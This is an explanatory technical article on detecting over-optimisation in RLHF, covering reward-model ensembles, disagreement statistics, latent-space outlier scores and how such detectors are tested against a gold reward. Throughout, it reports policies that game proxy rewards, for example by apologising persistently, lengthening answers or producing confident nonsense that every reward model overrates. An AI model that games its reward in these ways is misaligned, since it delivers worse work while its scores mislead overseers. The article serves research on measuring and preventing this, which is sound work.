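# Reward-model ensemble disagreement and latent-space outliers as signals of over-optimisation

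## The gap between proxy and gold reward, and how a detector of it is judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human preferences. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then optimise the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model estimates quality from a limited sample of choices, so some responses score well for reasons that have little to do with quality. Optimisation makes those responses more common along with the good ones, and if developers carry it far enough, the score goes up while quality goes down. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and many papers class it as a form of reward hacking.

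Developers can see the reward model's score at every step of training, but they learn the true quality of responses only when they pay to measure it. Two cheap signals might help them detect over-optimisation. One is disagreement among several reward models (an ensemble), measured by how far apart their scores for the same response are. The other is an outlier score, which measures how far a reward model's internal representation of a response is from its representations of ordinary responses. To test either signal, researchers need an experiment in which they know the true quality, and a standard that a worthless signal would fail.

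### Training a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a pretrained language model. Developers first fine-tune this model on demonstrations of good responses to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask annotators which is better, since people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

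The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns those choices into scores. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximise the average log-probability of the annotators' choices. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the entries in the model's final internal vector, the embedding. In LLaMA 7B, the embedding has 4,096 entries.

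The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the fit. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change it either. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, usually through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the SFT model.

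KL divergence measures that drift. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n, researchers use a formula that depends on n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Both methods exploit whatever the reward model gets wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then apologised persistently and collected inflated reward, and the training run collapsed.

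### The gold-reward test bed

Tracking quality over a whole course of optimisation takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold score played no part in the optimisation, but they could check it at every stage.

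One prompt from the experiment shows what this looks like up close. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy's best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 the proxy's favourite was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The trend is not clean on a single prompt (at n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge). Averaged over many prompts, it is smooth. Writing d for the square root of KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with

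- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a governs the curve's early rise, and b governs the bend that follows. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the origin. The researchers also failed to find a satisfactory curve for the proxy reward.

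Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward held up longer. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence, because only two policy sizes were compared. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, both while gold reward was rising and while it was falling, so the same KL divergence does not indicate the same amount of optimisation under the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping early, though the authors suspected that this result depends on hyperparameters.

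These are small models from 2022, but the same rise and fall has since appeared in many other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experimental setup with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the option of flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their GPT-4-judged win rates quite well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the existence of a peak. An April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as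 consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest modern successor. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. Gao's team had no clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels). Their theory, which treats the gold rewards of candidate responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with log M, so each tenfold increase in data raises that limit by the same fixed amount.

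### A worked example

In a hypothetical best-of-n run with a = 1 and b = 0.25, gold reward is d − 0.25d². To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that proxy reward equals d, though real proxy scores are only roughly linear.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | What a detector should report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A low reading |
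| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A warning, now or shortly before |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | A clear alarm |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 | 4 | A still higher reading |

Gold reward peaks at d = a/2b = 2, where it equals a²/4b = 1. (A caption in the 2022 paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) At d = 4 the responses are no better than the SFT model's, although proxy reward is at its highest so far. The rows for d = 1 and d = 3 have the same gold reward, but the developer should continue optimising at d = 1 and should have stopped well before d = 3. She can't tell these cases apart from the proxy column because proxy reward rises by the same amount at each step.

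The values in the gap column are meaningful only if the proxy and gold scores are on a common scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap as proxy performance minus true performance and notes that it depends on the proxy's units and offset. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxies so that their implied preference probabilities matched the gold model's.

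Even when proxy and gold reward are on a common scale, the gap between them can widen without over-optimisation. Suppose proxy reward is the sum of gold reward and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the expected gold reward is then that proxy reward times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, it is half the proxy reward. Selecting more strongly for proxy reward therefore widens the gap without limit, but expected gold reward keeps rising too. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This effect alone can't make gold reward peak and then fall. They attribute the observed decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained, where the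 relation between score and quality weakens. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

A detector might track the gap between proxy and gold reward but miss the point where gold reward starts to fall, or it might identify that point but be useless for distinguishing individual responses, so each of these abilities needs a separate test.

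### Ranking responses within a prompt

In the ranking test, researchers compute the detector's reading for each response in a batch with known proxy and gold rewards, then check whether the responses with the largest gaps have the highest readings. They usually summarise the result as a correlation, which can depend decisively on how they pool the data.

Suppose a batch holds three responses to an easy prompt, with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three to a hard prompt, with gaps of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. A detector gives scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the easy prompt, and 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 on the hard one. The correlation across all six responses is 0.99, but within each prompt it is −1 because the detector ranks the responses in reverse order. Its scores separate the hard prompt from the easy one, which doesn't help anyone choose among responses to the same prompt.

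Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same effect in real scores. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate responses to each, and had GPT-5 score every response from 0 to 100. Over the whole dataset, the scores correlated with the reference labels at r = 0.47. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both, the correlation fell to 0.27. Picking the top-scored response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. This happened because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81% of the variance in the reference labels, was between prompts. Adding deliberately bad responses to the pool raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but did not make the judge any better at telling similar responses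 apart.

All five judges that Landesberg tried on a 500-prompt sample had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Part of the poor selection came from coarse scoring, since the main judge used only about 20 distinct values and two thirds of its comparisons were ties. On matched pairs, asking this judge which of two responses was better recovered 61% of the possible gain, while scoring them separately recovered 21%. The study used fixed judges and fixed responses, with no training run, and did not test a detector of over-optimisation. But the decomposition is arithmetic, so it applies to any two quantities measured across prompts. Disagreement among reward models could easily be higher on obscure prompts, where the gap between proxy and gold reward is also larger.

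Working within prompts also helps because a reward model's Bradley–Terry fit leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so part of the variation in gaps between prompts may be an arbitrary result of training. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes that part from both sides of the comparison.

A within-prompt correlation can still overstate how good a detector is. The gap is proxy reward minus gold reward, so in the noise example above a high proxy reward alone predicts a large gap, and a detector that only reproduced the proxy reward would score well. Comparing responses with nearly equal proxy rewards reduces this problem. It also helps to examine the responses with the highest proxy rewards separately, because optimisation selects those. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticises comparisons of average proxy and gold reward for missing discrepancies among the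 highest-scoring responses, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how well a response's proxy rank matches its true utility within a fixed pool of candidates.

### Moving before the peak

In the timing test, researchers plot gold reward and the detector's average reading over a whole run to see which turns first. They take both measurements at successive checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) or, for best-of-n, at increasing values of n. A detector that moves only after gold reward has dropped is of some use for analysing the run afterwards, but it has to move at or before the peak in gold reward to help prevent the drop.

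*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. Gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, but proxy score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. By step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this pattern recurs in such runs, with training reward looking healthy throughout while outside evaluations peak and then decline.

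The researcher has to define "moves" in advance. Many candidate signals climb smoothly from the first step, so anyone who can see the gold curve can always find a threshold that such a signal crosses at the right moment. A fair test sets the threshold on some runs and applies it to others. It also has to include healthy runs, in which gold reward never falls. *EvalStop* (2026), which concerns shared platforms running many RLHF jobs, shows why. Rules that stopped every job at a fixed fraction of its length wasted the least computing, but they also halted 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were hacking the reward and still halted 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in both. EvalStop's own rule did far better, with 98.3% precision and false alarms on 1.5% of healthy runs, but it used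 an independent evaluation signal, which disagreement and outlier scores are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Adding something to KL divergence and length

A detector can do well on timing and correlate strongly with the gap across checkpoints without containing any information about reward hacking, because any two quantities that both grow during training will correlate. Nearly everything grows during a training run, including the step count, the KL divergence, the gap and often the length of the responses.

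In the worked example the gap is d − (d − 0.25d²) = 0.25d², a quarter of the KL divergence. KL divergence therefore correlates perfectly with the gap, although for best-of-n one can compute it from n without reading any responses. Even the table's row numbers (1, 2, 3, 4) correlate with the gap at 0.98. Adding checkpoints doesn't help much, because fifty checkpoints from one run all lie on the same rising line and are closer to one observation than to fifty.

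KL divergence alone does not show how large b is. In a second invented run with a better reward model, b = 0.125 and gold reward peaks at d = 4 instead of d = 2. At 9 nats, gold reward in the original run has fallen to 0.75 and is still falling, while in the second run it is 1.88 and still rising. A detector is worth using if it reads higher in the run with the worse reward model at the same KL divergence.

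That comparison is central to the added-information test, and researchers can make it in a few ways. With best-of-n, they can fix n, which fixes KL divergence, and compare reward models trained on different amounts of data. With reinforcement learning, they can match checkpoints from different runs by KL divergence. They can also fit a regression that predicts the gap from KL divergence and length, add the detector's reading, and check whether predictions improve on held-out runs. Even a high raw correlation across the checkpoints of one run does not show whether the detector adds information.

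Length belongs among the controls because optimisation can raise reward largely by making responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared reward before and after PPO inside each bucket. On two of its datasets, 70% to 90% of the gain in reward came from the shift towards longer responses, and the rest came from higher scores at a given length. A detector that responds to long outputs might therefore appear to track the gap between proxy and gold reward when it is only tracking length. The same bucketing can be used to check whether higher detector readings still go with larger gaps among responses of similar length.

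A detector has room to improve on KL divergence, which is a crude measure of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise KL divergence without affecting either reward, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows theoretically that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. But if the law from Aouad and colleagues holds up, developers could use the size of their preference dataset to set a sensible KL budget before training, and a detector would have to improve on that budget too.

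### A gold reward that is itself a model

All of these tests depend on the gold reward, which in most experiments is itself a neural network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual defence, that a small reward model imitating a large one is analogous to a large reward model imitating people. This analogy is reasonable for studying limited capacity and limited data, but weaker for studying errors that models share.

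Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warned that their results might not transfer to human preferences because reward models correlate substantially with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this problem in models acting as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

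If the proxy and the gold model in the test bed both overrate confident, well-formatted nonsense, optimisation produces more of it, both scores rise, and the measured gap stays near zero. A detector that flags those responses is then penalised for a false alarm, while one that misses them is credited. This favours detectors that share the gold model's errors, which is a problem when the detectors are themselves reward models. Random noise in the gold scores makes detectors even harder to judge. Larger gold models don't settle the matter. Even with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things they have yet to test. Researchers don't need a gold model for tasks with an exact checker, such as some mathematics and programming tasks, so a detector's record on those tasks deserves extra weight.

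## Building a reward-model ensemble and measuring its disagreement

Disagreement in an ensemble is a useful signal only if the reward models give similar scores to ordinary responses and make different errors on unusual ones. Identical models would never disagree, so developers first decide what to vary between them. Each model must still be trained well, or the scores will differ on every response. Developers then put the scores on the same scale and choose a statistic to summarise their spread.

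### What differs between members

Pretraining a separate language model for each member is the most compute-intensive way to make an ensemble varied. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. Five models with different pretraining seeds make a pretrain ensemble, and five models fine-tuned from one copy make a finetune ensemble. Pretrain ensembles were more robust than finetune ensembles.

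Developers can avoid that cost by building on models that different companies have already pretrained. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined evaluators from four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but with extended training the reward kept climbing while accuracy on school-level maths problems fell. This was a hard test for an ensemble, since one of the four evaluators was the model in training, and none was a reward model trained on preferences.

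Most ensembles start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a model on the same data and changed only the seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also varied the learning rate and the dropout rate, and started members from different checkpoints of a single SFT run. Fine-tuning five models takes far less compute than pretraining five, but the developer still has to hold five full models in memory and run every response through all of them.

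The preference data can differ too. In bootstrapping, each member trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the comparisons, so it sees about 63% of the distinct ones. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member the full dataset, because reward models trained on less data have higher validation loss. But members that share a dataset can differ only through random choices in training, so their spread does not measure how the scores would have changed if annotators had labelled different comparisons. For example, if bulleted answers happened to win too often in that dataset, all five members can learn to overrate bullets.

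### Adapters and shared backbones

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of parameters that different ensemble designs need. If the Transformer (the network that turns text into an embedding) has M parameters and the output layer, or head, has L, then k separate reward models need k(M + L) parameters. If the models share one Transformer and have separate heads, they need only M + kL.

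Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between these. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a small learned correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a W₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, the two matrices hold about 65,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as W₀. If each member has its own adapter with A parameters in total, the ensemble needs M + kL + kA parameters.

| What differs | Training | Parameters in memory, five members of 7 billion | Passes per response |
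|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Five pretraining runs, five fine-tunings | 35 billion | 5 |
| Architecture | Five fine-tunings of existing models | The sum of the members' sizes | 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed or preference data | Five fine-tunings | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | Five small fine-tunings | About 7.1 billion | 5 |
| Heads only | One fine-tuning | 7 billion, plus about 20,000 | 1 |

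LoRA saves memory more than computation. Each adapter changes the internal vectors from layer to layer, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through the network.

Sharing a base model makes ensemble members more alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the spread of a plain LoRA ensemble was a poor measure of uncertainty, and suspected that its members were too similar. They added a training term to make the adapters differ more. The term stacks the members' A matrices into one matrix and favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For five adapters whose A matrices have a single row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √5, about 2.24, if they are perpendicular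 and equally long. Because the term acts on weights rather than scores, members with very different adapters may still overrate the same responses.

With five members, this method trained 1.25% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B and 4.53% of those of OPT-350M. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy on held-out preferences was 68.5% for full fine-tuning, 71.0% for plain LoRA and 72.0% for the diverse version. On OPT-350M, all three were within 0.3 points. These accuracies are for the ensemble's average score. The evidence about its spread comes from a plot of standard deviation against KL divergence. The plain ensemble's spread rose sharply between 0 and 50 nats, which made it hard to tell responses with high gold reward from the over-optimised ones at roughly 50 to 100 nats. The diverse ensemble's spread rose gradually, which is an improvement but does not show that the spread provides any information beyond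 KL divergence.

Zhai and colleagues also optimised a policy against the diverse ensemble's mean reward on a summarisation task, and the policy still over-optimised. When they subtracted a penalty based on the ensemble's standard deviation, gold reward no longer declined across four seeds. Their question-answering results deserve less weight because the gold model, which they chose for its larger training set, had 3 billion parameters and the proxy had 7 billion.

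Their training loss also makes the spread harder to interpret. It compares the average of the five scores with the annotators' choice, so it constrains only the average. Two members' scores could drift by equal amounts in opposite directions without changing the loss, and some of the measured disagreement may come from this drift.

Ensembling only the heads takes even less memory and time. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and uses the lowest of the three scores as the reward. It compares this with an ensemble of three full reward models, judging both with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. Over 15 epochs of PPO, averaged across three seeds, the two ensembles reached similar gold reward, while with a single reward model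 the gold reward rose and then fell. The shared model needed one epoch of reward training, whereas the full ensemble needed three and failed to prevent over-optimisation after only one. The paper describes the savings in memory and time as tremendous but gives no figures for them.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the minimum as a training reward, but not whether the spread among heads follows the proxy–gold gap. There is reason to doubt that it does, because if the shared network maps a good response and a bad one to the same embedding, each head gives the two responses the same score. They cite 2022 summarisation experiments by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which such an ensemble was better calibrated than a single model but its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

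Zhang and colleagues compared heads and adapters directly, using three-member ensembles on LLaMA 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained against the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and those trained against the shared-head ensemble scored 4.20 ± 0.10, too close to show which is better. Adapters trained on a Transformer that had never learned to predict rewards did badly, so the researchers first trained the whole shared model on one preference dataset, then trained adapters on another. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, similarly found that small heads on a frozen network work much better if that network comes from an existing reward model.

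Ramé and colleagues reduced the compute needed to run an ensemble to that of a single reward model. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights. This works because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough together that their average is also a good model, so it would not work for a pretrain ensemble. A policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. However, the averaged model gives only one score, so a developer who also wants to measure disagreement has to keep the original members and run them separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead estimates uncertainty from a single reward model's embeddings, without an ensemble.

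### Making scores comparable

The Bradley–Terry fit leaves a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt x, so the constant can differ between ensemble members. Part of it comes from random initialisation. When a linear head trains on fixed embeddings, each pair of responses changes the head's weights along the difference between their embeddings, so whatever the embeddings have in common, such as features of the prompt, cancels out. The head's weights on those features therefore keep their random initial values, which differ between seeds.

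If a member adds an arbitrary constant to its scores for every response to a prompt, the ensemble's average shifts equally for all of them and their ranking doesn't change. Taking the minimum can change the ranking. For example, if one of two members scores every response 10 points too high, the minimum nearly always comes from the other member, so the ensemble is effectively a single model. Medians have the same problem.

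The offset also distorts standard deviations, though less obviously. Suppose that, apart from the 10-point offset, the high-scoring member scores one response 1 point higher than its partner does and another 1 point lower. Without the offset, the standard deviation is 0.5 for both responses, so the members disagree equally about them. The raw scores differ by 11 on the first response and 9 on the second, so their standard deviations are 5.5 and 4.5. A detector using raw scores would flag the first response ahead of the second because of an arbitrary constant.

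Eisenstein and colleagues removed the constant by changing the training objective. Let J(r) be the average log-probability of the annotators' choices, and let y⁺ and y⁻ be the preferred and rejected responses. The new objective is to maximise

J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign, but the term is a penalty and has to be subtracted from a quantity that training maximises.) If a pair's scores sum to s, adding c to both makes the sum s + 2c, and the penalty is smallest at c = −s/2. Scores of 7 and 5 become 1 and −1. Their difference is still 2, so the predicted preference is the same, but each member now has a reason to choose the same constant. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that leaving it out can inflate standard deviations. Reward models trained on absolute labels for single responses, such as whether a summary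 is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant and need no correction.

The penalty centres scores on the training pairs, but on new prompts it works only as well as the members generalise. Members may also differ in scale, for example because one that trains for longer may give more extreme scores, and it would then dominate the spread. Developers usually correct for this by standardising the scores. They score a fixed set of SFT responses to held-out prompts, compute each member's mean and standard deviation on that set, and use those values to rescale the member's scores for the rest of the run. Recomputing the values at every checkpoint would remove the growth in spread that the developers are looking for.

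Standardising removes only one constant per member, so offsets that vary by prompt remain. If the members were trained without the penalty, a developer can correct for these offsets by scoring several SFT responses to each prompt and subtracting each member's average for that prompt. The baseline should not be the policy's own responses, because if a member overrates all of them equally, subtracting their average hides the error.

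### Choosing a statistic

Most papers measure disagreement by the variance of the members' scores for a response, or by its square root, the standard deviation. Both react to spread in either direction and to any constant offsets left between members. With five members and normally distributed errors, the standard deviation's sampling error is about a third of its value, so an average over a batch is more reliable than the value for one response. Zhai and colleagues divide by the number of members, while *RewardUQ* divides by one less. For five members, this makes *RewardUQ*'s standard deviation 12% larger, so a threshold set under one convention is wrong under the other.

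Disagreement can also be measured as the spread, across members, of the difference between their scores for two responses to the same prompt. Each member's constant C(x) cancels in the subtraction, and best-of-n selects a response based on the same differences. The drawback is that the result depends on the comparison response, for which an SFT response to the same prompt is a sensible default.

Rank correlation also discards scale, because it depends only on how each member orders the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 training steps and computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of reward models' rankings. However, rank correlation describes a set of responses, so it can't flag a single bad one, and it treats a swap between near-equal responses like any other swap. As a policy narrows towards one style of answer, its responses to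 a prompt may become nearly interchangeable, and the correlation could then fall even though the members hardly disagree about quality.

The mean minus the minimum depends on the lowest-scoring member. If four members give a score of 1, the standard deviation is 0.8 whether the fifth gives −1 or 3, but the mean minus the minimum is 1.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. This greater sensitivity to a low outlier is useful if the policy has found something that most members overrate. The statistic also grows with the size of the ensemble. For independent normal errors, it averages 0.85 standard deviations with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, so values from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable.

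### Limited data and divided raters

None of these statistics measures how much people disagree about a response. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let p be a member's predicted probability that annotators prefer one response to another, and p̄ the average over members. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next annotator's choice. The first term on the right is the members' estimate of how much comes from the annotators themselves, and the second is disagreement among the members. If all five members predict 0.5, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from the first term. If they predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is still 0.25, but disagreement accounts for 0.162 of it.

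The first kind of uncertainty is large in practice. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60% to 75%. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, five well-trained reward models will each score A higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so their disagreement is near zero even though people are divided. Collecting more comparisons reduces disagreement among the models but doesn't change the 70–30 split among people.

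Label noise can raise ensemble disagreement indirectly. Noisy labels constrain the members less when comparisons are few, and Ramé and colleagues argue that separate training runs memorise mislabelled examples in different ways. High disagreement is still weak evidence that a response is controversial.

### Three responses and five members

In an invented example, five ensemble members with comparable scores rate three responses to one prompt. Response A is decent, and B and C are bad.

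| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.0, 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| B | 2.6, 0.3, 2.4, 0.1, 2.2 | 1.52 | 1.09 | 0.43 | 1.42 |
| C | 2.3, 2.2, 2.4, 2.3, 2.2 | 2.28 | 0.07 | 2.21 | 0.08 |

Three of the five members overrate B, which gives it a higher mean than A, so an ensemble that only averages would choose B. The median favours B even more (2.2 against 1.1), since most members are wrong. Subtracting the standard deviation from each mean correctly ranks A above B. The developer can also subtract a fraction of the standard deviation, but A ranks higher only if that fraction is more than about 0.44.

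B also stands out on the other statistics. Three members score it 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than A, and two score it 0.7 or 0.8 points lower. The first two members' rankings of the three responses have a Spearman correlation of −0.5.

C passes every check. All five members score it above A, by between 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the standard deviation of those differences is only 0.14. C has the highest mean and the smallest spread, so it ranks first on the mean minus the standard deviation, and would still rank first under any heavier penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real example, a long reply that failed to answer the user but that every ensemble member rated positively. A disagreement penalty in training discourages responses like B but doesn't stop the policy from producing more like C.

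## What tests show about disagreement and the proxy–gold gap

Disagreement would be a good detector if most of the bad responses a policy learns were like response B in the example above, which split the ensemble, rather than like C, which every member overrated. Only experiments can show which kind is more common. Some experiments compare disagreement with reward-model error on a fixed set of responses, without optimising anything. Others penalise disagreement during optimisation and check whether gold reward improves. The most direct test is to plot disagreement beside the proxy–gold gap while a policy trains, but very few experiments do this.

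### Error on fixed sets of responses

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They built ensembles on small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each member a new random output layer and fine-tuned its whole network, weighting each comparison by 2 or 0 at random so that each member learned from about half the data.

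Because a single human choice doesn't show how wrong a predicted probability is, the researchers trained an "oracle" model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained the ensembles on labels sampled from it. For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. The Spearman correlation between error and disagreement ranged from about 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. If the two are related like jointly normal variables, a correlation of 0.36 means that the comparison with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger reward models helped a little, and the random weighting made no significant difference.

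Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose training data. They drew random batches of 16 comparisons and took the human label only for the comparison with the highest variance in each batch, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen at random. This result is ambiguous by itself, because no selection method can beat random choice if all the comparisons are about equally informative. Together with the weak correlation, it suggests that the variance was a poor guide.

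They attributed this to the members being too similar, since all had started from one pretrained model. A reward model can learn from relatively few comparisons only because it stays close to what pretraining taught it, so members with the same starting point can't differ much. They suggested pretraining several models instead. They also speculated that an ensemble of thousands might be enough, which looks optimistic given how little the correlation rose between 3 members and 42.

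The correlation pools comparisons from many documents, so it doesn't show how well disagreement ranks responses to the same prompt. The researchers also did not optimise a policy against their ensembles, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement detects responses that exploit those reward models.

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, brings this kind of test up to date with much larger models. It compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

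- an ensemble of small neural-network heads on a frozen language model,
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters,
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation with random parts of the embedding switched off, and
- a Bayesian linear head, a single output layer with a probability distribution over its weights.

The base models were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which are built on Qwen3 and have 0.6 to 8 billion. The researchers used LoRA and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with known preferences.

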